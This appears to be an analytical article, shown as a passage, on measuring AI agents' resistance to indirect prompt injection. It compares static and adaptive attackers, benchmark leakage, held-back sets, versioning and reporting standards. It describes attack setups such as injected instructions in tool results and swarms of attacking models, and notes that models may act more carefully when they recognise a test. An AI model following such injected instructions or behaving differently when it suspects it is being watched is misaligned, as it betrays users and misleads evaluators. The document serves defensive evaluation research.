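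The sub-1% scores of later Gemini models are harder to explain by memorisation. The IPI Arena organisers may have given Google the attacks on its own Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those are only 344 of the 2,679 stored attacks. If the replay used the same 2,679, fewer than 27 worked against each later model. Even if all the successful ones were attacks on other companies' models, each later model resisted about 99% of the attacks that Google would not have received this way.

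This evidence has two gaps. Participants reused templates, so some attacks on other companies' models closely resemble the ones on Gemini. And if Google ran the replay itself, it must have had the whole set of attacks by then, although that doesn't mean Google trained on them. Testing on a random set of attacks that no developer has seen would give much better evidence.

Anthropic calls the ART benchmark "held-out" and says that it has no access to the test scenarios or the models' outputs. Sponsors of the competition, including Anthropic, did receive the attacks that participants had collected. Both statements can be true if Gray Swan kept the test scenarios separate, but Anthropic doesn't explain how much the test overlaps with the attacks it received. Because the test is held back, Anthropic also couldn't read the transcripts to find out why Opus 4.6 unexpectedly did worse on ART with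 extended reasoning than without it. The difference was only about one scenario, so it may well have been chance.

Training on known attacks is legitimate if the model learns something general from them. How well that learning generalises seems to depend on how varied the attacks are. A third of the LLMail-Inject attacks still succeeded against SecAlign, even though it was trained to resist prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on attacks from an automated attacker that they rewarded for trying different strategies. Each of six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average was about 3% to 4%. These results are encouraging, but the team tested its own defence, and large models may not behave like small ones.

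### Recognising the test

A model that suspects a test may act more carefully than it would in real use. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 reasoned about whether it was being tested more often than Opus 4.1 did, mostly in unusual or unrealistic environments. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and concluded that this reasoning was not hiding bad behaviour to a significant degree. The finding comes from a general assessment of the model's behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

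If attacks rarely succeeded mainly because models recognise tests, they should succeed more often in realistic scenarios. In the IPI Arena, attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which the organisers built from real projects and transcripts. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because coding scenarios differ from the others in many ways besides realism. Comparing pairs of scenarios that have the same task and attack but differ in realism would be much more convincing.

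A model can also resist an attack because it recognises that the requested action is harmful, even though it doesn't reliably ignore instructions in emails and web pages. Such a model would look secure on a benchmark where every goal is obviously malicious. It might still follow injected instructions that look innocent, and an attacker could combine several of these to cause harm.

### Attackers that adapt

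The most direct test of whether a model has really become more secure is to have someone try new attacks on it. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Google's own experience supports this, as adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against defences for Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

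The best-known study of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), which tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, both automated and human. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* summarises the results as a rise in attack success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

He and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful static attack against each defence had an average ASR of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. This gap was 20.1 points, and on a small Llama model it was 11.5. Adaptation may account for only part of these gaps, because the static tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive tests covered 40 that the researchers had chosen for being vulnerable. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show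 how much of the increase came from adaptation.

Google DeepMind's study is the most useful for separating the explanations, because the attacker starts from scratch on each model. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is harmless and unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details. Because the goals are harmless, a model can't do well just by recognising malicious actions.

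The attacker is 16 copies of a language model that work in teams and share notes. Each copy can make up to 20 attempts per scenario, for a maximum of 320. The researchers switched off the external safeguards on the Gemini models. They report how often a model resists, but this table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of scenarios that the attacker broke.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
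|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Argon resisted all 100 scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash, but only 87 when the attacker was another copy of Argon, and 66 when that copy used its full budget. Testing with only the weaker attacker could have suggested that Google had solved the problem. In a separate comparison, two other weak attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each broke Argon about 3% of the time, so their true success rate may be low enough that a test of 100 scenarios could easily record it as zero.

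Argon was the strongest attacker against every model, including itself, so general ability is a more likely explanation for its lead in attacking itself than self-knowledge. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, Argon succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the three Flash models succeeded in 18% to 30%.

The table is also good evidence of real hardening. When Argon attacked with 150 attempts, the ASR fell from 97% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 69% on 3.7 Flash and 13% on Argon itself. Memorising old attacks would not have helped much, since the attacker looked for new ones each time. The safeguards were off and the goals were harmless, so neither safeguards nor refusals of harmful goals can explain the improvement. Google tested its own models on scenarios it wrote itself, but this should affect the comparison between its models less than the comparison with its competitors.

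The results show that Argon sometimes follows instructions from the wrong source, but the third column doesn't measure the risk of serious harm. A model that records an unwanted blood pressure reading might still refuse to send out a customer's passwords. How often following such instructions would lead to damage depends on what the agent can do and on whether the model notices that an action is dangerous.

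The 320-attempt limit isn't a natural one either. In one experiment, the researchers let Argon save successful attacks and use them as ideas in later scenarios. Starting with none saved, it broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95% of scenarios within 150 attempts, compared with 65% when it couldn't save anything. The number of attempts per scenario was the same in both cases, so a tester who reports only that number leaves out something important about the attacker.

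All of these attacks were also single messages in a tool result. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells security products, and they studied prompts that users send directly. Even so, a model that resists one hostile message may not resist a series of them.

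### How one test went from the floor to the ceiling

In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning on its computer-use test, in which the agent operates a screen. The automated attacker Shade made 200 attempts per scenario, and none of them worked. Anthropic wrote that the model had "fully saturated" the test and promised to develop stronger attacks.

Three months later, in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported results from a stronger version of Shade. These are the figures with extended reasoning and no safeguards, with scenarios counted on the assumption that there were 14:

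| Model | Old attacker, scenarios broken in 200 attempts | New attacker, ASR for one attempt | New attacker, scenarios broken in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 14 | 41.8% | 13 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 14 | 28.0% | 11 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 14 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 |

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0% to 78.6% without any change to the model. The 0% meant only that one attacker had failed, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the model was secure.

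Anthropic attributes the change to the attacker and doesn't mention new environments. Both the old and new rates are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, although Anthropic may have replaced some of them. Anthropic describes the new test as a simplified scenario in which the agent always encounters the injection, and expects lower rates in real use.

With a single attempt, the new attacker did worse than the old one on Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, and the ASR fell from 28.4% to 19.0%. The new attacker also made the test too hard to distinguish Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts, where their scores are exactly the same. Only the single-attempt rates suggest that Opus 4.6 is more robust.

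Anthropic made the change much easier to interpret by running the old attacker on Opus 4.6 and the new attacker on the older models. Without extended reasoning, the old attacker broke Opus 4.5 in 28.6% of scenarios and Opus 4.6 in 7.1%. The sample is small, so this means only four broken scenarios against one, but at least both models faced the same attacker.

The coding tests seem to have changed in a similar way. In February 2026, Shade did not break Opus 4.6 in any coding scenario, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In July, it broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios with extended reasoning and in 38 without. It is more likely that Shade had improved than that Opus 4.8 is much less robust than Opus 4.6.

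Anthropic says in the July card that Shade had learned to attack these 40 scenarios on earlier models before it attacked the latest ones. This puts the test somewhere between a static benchmark and a fully adaptive attack. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in coding, but a low attack success rate could partly reflect that Shade was trained on other models. Training Shade on Opus 5 and running the test again would show how much this affects the result.

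### Where a fixed set keeps its value

These examples also support an objection to adaptive testing. If replacing the attacker can change a result from 0% to 79%, two companies that each use their own attacker can't compare their models. Most outsiders also can't buy tests from Gray Swan, as Anthropic can, or run 16 copies of Argon, as Google can.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* acknowledges that almost nobody can rerun earlier adaptive attacks on a new model, because researchers usually withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. The DeepMind team found only one open attacker that it could reproduce. That attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The team's own method, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker, broke the same model in 6 within 25 attempts, but the difference is too small to prove much.

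An adaptive attacker can therefore have a success rate near zero too, so calling an attacker "adaptive" doesn't guarantee that it is strong. In DeepMind's own scenarios, GLM-5.3 successfully attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash 89% of the time, compared with 7.5% on AgentDojo. The attacker and target model were the same, but the AgentDojo test had malicious goals, fewer attempts and Google's external defences switched on, so the two rates measure very different things.

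An adaptive test can also overstate the risk because, as Anthropic points out, a real attacker usually knows less about the target and risks detection with every attempt. This is a good reason not to treat the resulting rate as a forecast, but it doesn't make a score of zero on a static test more trustworthy.

With a fixed set of attacks, everyone can face exactly the same test, and the two phases of LLMail-Inject show why this is useful. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran two versions of Microsoft's text classifier on the attacks from each phase that had triggered the email tool, and measured how many it detected:

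| Classifier | Detected, first-phase attacks | Detected, second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |

The update improved detection by 6 to 7 points on the same attacks, but the attacks became about 18 or 19 points harder to detect between the first phase and the second. Comparing the original classifier in the first phase with the updated one in the second would therefore show a 12-point drop in detection, as if the update had made the classifier worse. Separating the two effects requires stored attacks.

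Even when scores are near zero, a fixed set of attacks can also show whether a small update has made a model more vulnerable. Repeating a full adaptive attack after every update would cost much more, and its results would vary from run to run.

Zou and Anthropic warn that static benchmarks can create a false sense of security. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells adaptive testing, but the results for PromptArmor, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 support the argument. When a developer reports an ASR near zero, a buyer should ask how the same attacker did against an older model and how a stronger attacker did against the new one.

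## Releasing, refreshing and retiring the benchmark

A fixed set of attacks supports fair comparisons only as long as developers have not trained on it. Its builder therefore has to decide who may see the attacks, when to add new ones and when to stop using the old ones.

### Who sees the attacks

If the builder publishes every attack, anyone can rerun the test and check the verdicts, but attackers get working attacks and developers can train on the test. Keeping the attacks private slows down both, but outsiders have to trust the builder's results. A builder can also publish the scenarios, tools and judge without the attacks. Outsiders can then look for unfair scenarios or collect their own attacks, but they can't reproduce a published score.

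| Benchmark | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | The collected attacks, with the result at each stage | – |
| b3 | A weaker set of attacks | The 210 strongest attacks |
| IPI Arena | Scenarios, judging system and 95 attacks | The other attacks |
| ART | "Test cases", according to the plan | A leaderboard, according to the plan |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* says ART's leaderboard is private to prevent misuse and overfitting to known attacks. The paper does not make clear whether the "test cases" were only the scenarios or also included the attacks.

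Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, calls the 95 public IPI Arena attacks safe to publish because they don't compromise proprietary systems. But the attacks work on Qwen3 VL, which people run on their own machines, so nobody can update every copy.

Gray Swan has a commercial reason to keep the rest private. Forbes' profile of the company, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, reports that it uses the Arena data to train two of its products, the automated attacker Shade and Cygnal, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. If a company puts Cygnal around its agent and tests the agent with stored Arena attacks, a low ASR may only mean that Cygnal had learned from those attacks. Forbes also notes that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's models haven't led these rankings,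 so there is no sign of favouritism, but outsiders can't check a private test for it.

A builder can reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden file on the first day, which doesn't reveal the attacks. When the builder retires the set and publishes the file, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm it is the original. This check doesn't prove that the builder ran the tests properly, so a second organisation should be able to run them too. UK AISI and CAISI received the full IPI Arena data, which Dziemian says lets them run the complete benchmark independently. CAISI plans to use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own measurements, but doesn't mention publishing scores.

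### How sharing wears out the test

Developers need examples of successful attacks to improve their models, so it makes sense to share some of the thousands collected. But training on those examples can stop those particular attacks much faster than it removes the underlying weakness.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, apparently the same team as He and colleagues. They ran two automated attackers against the small model Qwen3-4B. One found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. The most effective kind hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The larger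 collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three setups.

The researchers partly blame repetition, since an attacker that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in new words. Forty tasks is a small sample, but competition data is also full of reused templates and could have the same problem. A model trained on thousands of such attacks could do very well on a stored set from the same families, yet remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

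A held-back portion of the attacks can detect this. It works best if the builder chooses the portion at random, but the IPI Arena divided its attacks by model. Dziemian says that laboratories receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Four of the 13 models had open weights. With at most nine stored attacks per model and scenario, those four can account for up to 1,260 of the 2,679 stored attacks. Google could therefore have received up to 60% of the set, including the attacks on its own Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attack success rates below 1% for Google's later models come from this set, those models still resisted more than 97% of the attacks that Google didn't receive this way.

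When the held-back attacks differ from the shared ones, the tester needs an older model as a baseline. In this invented example, the developer received the attacks people had made against its old model.

| Model | ASR on shared attacks | ASR on held-back attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 20% |
| New model, if it improved in general | 25% | 10% |
| New model, if it mainly learned the shared attacks | 5% | 18% |

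The old model does worse on the shared attacks because people wrote them against it. A general improvement should lower the rates on the shared attacks and on the others by a similar proportion, but in the last row the rate falls by nine tenths on the shared attacks and by only one tenth on the others.

This check becomes weak as scores approach zero. Suppose 5 of 500 shared attacks and 10 of 500 held-back attacks succeed on a new model. If the model were equally resistant to both sets, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time.

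Hidden attacks also leak through testing. To replay them on a commercial model, the tester has to send them to the developer's servers, so the developer needs to agree not to keep them. A developer that tests ten versions of a model on the hidden set and releases the best one also starts to fit its model to the set, even if nobody there reads an attack.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend canaries, which are unique strings that a builder hides in the data. If a model can later reproduce the string, its developer probably trained on the file. If it can't, the developer could still have trained on rewritten attacks without the string. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suspect that models can improve by learning a benchmark's format, without seeing any of its items. Testing on a random held-back portion wouldn't reveal that, because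 it has the same format, but testing on new scenarios might.

### The later rounds of the IPI Arena

In March 2026, Dziemian announced quarterly updates to the IPI Arena, with new scenarios and the latest models. The competitions then took place more often than quarterly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company that entered its model Beam, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

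Published results are much scarcer. Gray Swan's *Latest News* has no results from a later round between the March post about the first competition and the next post, an unrelated one on 17 August. Reflection shows its Arena results in a chart but states no rates in the text. The new rounds may have kept the benchmark current for laboratories and government institutes, but a buyer who wants detailed public figures still has to rely mainly on the first competition.

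The first competition's rates, from 0.5% to 8.5%, would also be a poor baseline for measuring trends. Its organisers planned to test models both with and without extended reasoning in the next round, use more transcripts from real agents, and balance the number of scenarios across types of agent. These changes are sensible, but any of them, or a different group of participants, could raise or lower the ASR of a model that had not changed.

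Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan contest in which people attack production agents, including the software that customers use around the model. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues call testing on deployed systems "live evaluation". Live evaluation is more realistic, but a company can update its product during the contest, and nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions afterwards. The researchers suggest combining a live set with a stable one that allows comparisons over time.

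### Linking one version to the next

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues want a security benchmark to work like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. They write mainly about agents that look for software vulnerabilities, but the comparison is useful for benchmarks built from human attacks too. When statisticians change the basket, they can price the old and new goods in the same period so that the change doesn't look like inflation. Benchmark maintainers similarly need to test systems on the old and new attacks in the same period, so that a change in the attacks doesn't look like a change in security.

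A model's new score is hard to interpret when the benchmark may also have changed. The security company F5 updates its ranking of models every month, and higher scores are better. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), GPT-5.5 rose from 65.35 to 78.47 in July, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B rose from 77.58 to 81.13. The Qwen model has public weights that don't change, so its gain of 3.55 points must come from the test, the way F5 ran the model, or chance. Some of GPT-5.5's 13-point gain may have the same cause.

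A careful builder would create an overlap between versions in two ways. The first is to keep some old attacks as anchors in the new version, with the same scenarios, judge and settings. The anchors should come from many scenarios and source models, and some must still work on current models, because an attack that always fails can't link the two versions. The second is to run the complete old and new sets on the same models. At least one of these models should have open weights, because companies withdraw old commercial models.

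In this invented example, models P and Q are a year old and R is new.

| Model | ASR on the old set | ASR on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 60% |
| Q | 20% | 36% |
| R | Not yet tested | 24% |

R's ASR on the new set is a third lower than Q's, but a chart that joined Q's 20% on the old set to R's 24% on the new set would show security getting worse.

To estimate how R would do on the old set, the tester can convert the rates to odds, which are successes divided by failures. P's odds rise from 0.67 on the old set to 1.5 on the new one, and Q's rise from 0.25 to 0.5625, a factor of 2.25 in both cases. R's odds on the new set are 24/76, or about 0.316. Dividing by 2.25 gives 0.14, or an ASR of about 12%. Subtracting percentage points works less well. The gap is 20 points for P and 16 for Q, and subtracting either from a new-set ASR of 10% would give a negative rate.

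The tester should then run R on the old set to check the estimate. A result close to 12% would support it, while 2% would suggest that R's developer had trained on the old attacks. If the odds for P and Q had changed by very different factors, no single conversion would be valid, and the tester should report the two versions separately. Detecting such a difference takes at least two linking models, and five or six would be better.

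Anthropic published a second ART result for the same model, Opus 4.5, so readers can see that the test had changed and not the model.

### When to retire a set

If nobody retires a dataset, researchers may keep using it long after it is obsolete, as happened in intrusion detection. Intrusion-detection software looks for signs of an attack on a computer or network, and researchers test it on recorded activity that includes known attacks. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues write that some of these datasets became obsolete within two years of their release but stayed in widespread use for over a decade.

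Researchers probably keep using an old dataset partly because they want to compare new methods with published results, which exist only for that dataset. Each new paper that uses it gives the next researcher another reason to do the same. Linking versions of the benchmark removes much of this pressure, since researchers can move to newer attacks without losing the comparison.

A builder should set the retirement rule before seeing the results, because the people involved have interests in the decision. A company that sells testing benefits from declaring the old test obsolete, and a developer whose model leads the ranking may prefer to keep it. A reasonable rule would retire a set from ranking the leading models if any of these is true for two model releases in a row:

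- Fewer than six scenarios separate the best model from the fifth best, at the number of attempts that gives the widest gap.
- The ranking on the stored attacks no longer predicts the ranking on fresh ones.
- The held-back attacks show that most of the measured improvement is specific to attacks that developers have received.

The number is six because, with fewer scenarios separating two models, even a unanimous result isn't convincing evidence of a difference. If five scenarios separate two equally robust models, all five will favour the same model by chance about 6% of the time. With six scenarios, the figure is about 3%.

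By this standard, the benchmark that replaced ART was already close to retirement for ranking Claude models in July 2026. If only one of a scenario's roughly 40 attacks works, 15 random draws will include it 37.5% of the time. Sonnet 5, the fifth-best model, had an ASR of 5.9%, so attacks worked on it in at most four or five of the 28 scenarios, compared with one or two for Opus 5, which had an ASR of 2.0%. At most about six scenarios could separate the two models, and if there were that many, Sonnet 5 would do better in one or two of them.

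The same benchmark still separated Opus 5 from OpenAI's models, so a builder should retire a set for a particular comparison, not necessarily for every use. The rule also applies mainly to sets with scores near 0%. If scores are near 100%, the builder should first try fewer attempts per scenario, and may want to keep the set for testing more robust models.

Reflection's tests show how an old set can still be useful. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran one of AgentDojo's fixed templates on 11 open-weight models, using its own agent software and 949 episodes per model. These are some of the results without a protective instruction.

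| Model | ASR | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 60.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 83.5% |

The old attack still identifies models with a serious weakness, and it shows that DeepSeek fixed one between V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash. But resisting this attack doesn't show that the top models are secure. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Gemini 4 Argon, acting as the adaptive attacker, broke each of the top three models in 99 of 100 scenarios within 320 attempts.

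An old set can also catch regressions, which are attacks that had stopped working but work again after an update. A developer can replay the set on every new build and see which results changed. If attacks in six different scenarios now succeed and none has changed from succeeding to failing, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The set can also help evaluate a change outside the model. When Reflection added a short instruction to ignore commands in tool results, the attack success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that this measures resistance to one fixed attack, not to people who adapt their attacks to the instruction.

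### What new attacks cost

Prize money is the easiest cost to compare. This table divides each competition's prizes by what it produced.

| Competition | Prizes | Per attempt | Per success | Per stored attack | Per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | $171,800 | $0.10 | $2.77 | $37 | $3,900 |
| IPI Arena | $40,000 | $0.15 | $4.63 | $15 | $980 |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | $10,000 | $0.03 | $3.30 | – | $250 |

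ART cost less than the IPI Arena per successful attack but more than twice as much per stored attack. This is mainly because ART stored about one in 13 successful attacks, while the IPI Arena stored about one in three. The cost per stored attack therefore depends heavily on the builder's quota, and a low figure doesn't mean that the attacks were good value. If the goal is to tell models apart, the cost per scenario matters more, because extra attacks in the same scenario add little precision.

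Refreshing a benchmark gets more expensive as models improve. If the IPI Arena's prize money is divided among the models in proportion to attempts, each successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $1.70 and each one on Claude Opus 4.5 about $29. A new round with only robust models could cost several times as much per successful attack as the first round. Even so, four rounds a year with the first round's prizes would cost $160,000, slightly less than ART's single competition.

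Organisers can also extend a contest instead of paying more. When Microsoft announced LLMail-Inject, it reserved the right to do this if at least a tenth of the levels still had fewer than four successful teams on the closing date. The first phase ended two weeks later than announced, although Microsoft may have had other reasons for the extension.

Prizes are only part of the cost. Staff have to write scenarios and review verdicts, and someone has to pay to run the models. Participants also do a lot of work for little money. One participant, a security engineer at a games company, told Forbes he had entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. A competition that paid people for their time would cost much more.

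### What a published score should state

An ASR without its conditions can mislead even a careful reader. Schneier points out that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5, at 2.0%. Without the numbers of attempts, the two models would look almost equally secure. A published score should state:

- the version of the benchmark, when people wrote the attacks, and how many scenarios and stored attacks it contains
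- whether the attacks are direct or indirect, and how the builder selected them
- the source models, and whether the tested model or a close relative was among them
- the exact model tested, its reasoning setting, the software around it and any safeguards
- what the tester divided the successes by, the number of attempts, and whether the attacks were fixed or adapted to the model
- what counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong
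- a confidence interval that accounts for attacks sharing a scenario
- how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with and without attacks
- the score of at least one older model on the same version
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and which of the attacks the developer had received

Scores from an automated attacker should also come with a list of the models it was trained against. *Beam Model Technical Report* urges caution in comparing models on Gray Swan's Shade results, because Shade's prompt injection attacker was trained against Claude models.

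All this fits in a paragraph, as in this invented example: "In October 2026, an independent laboratory replayed version 3 (1,200 indirect attacks in 60 scenarios) on model M, with extended reasoning on and no filters. The builder had collected the attacks in June on eight other companies' models and kept up to three per model and scenario. With ten random stored attacks per scenario, the attack success rate was 8% (95% interval 3–13%, resampled by scenario), compared with 21% for last year's model L. A program checked for the harmful action, whether or not the agent disclosed it. Two people confirmed every success and found no missed successes among 500 failures. M completed 85% of tasks without attacks and 83% with them. M's developer paid for the test but had received none of the attacks."
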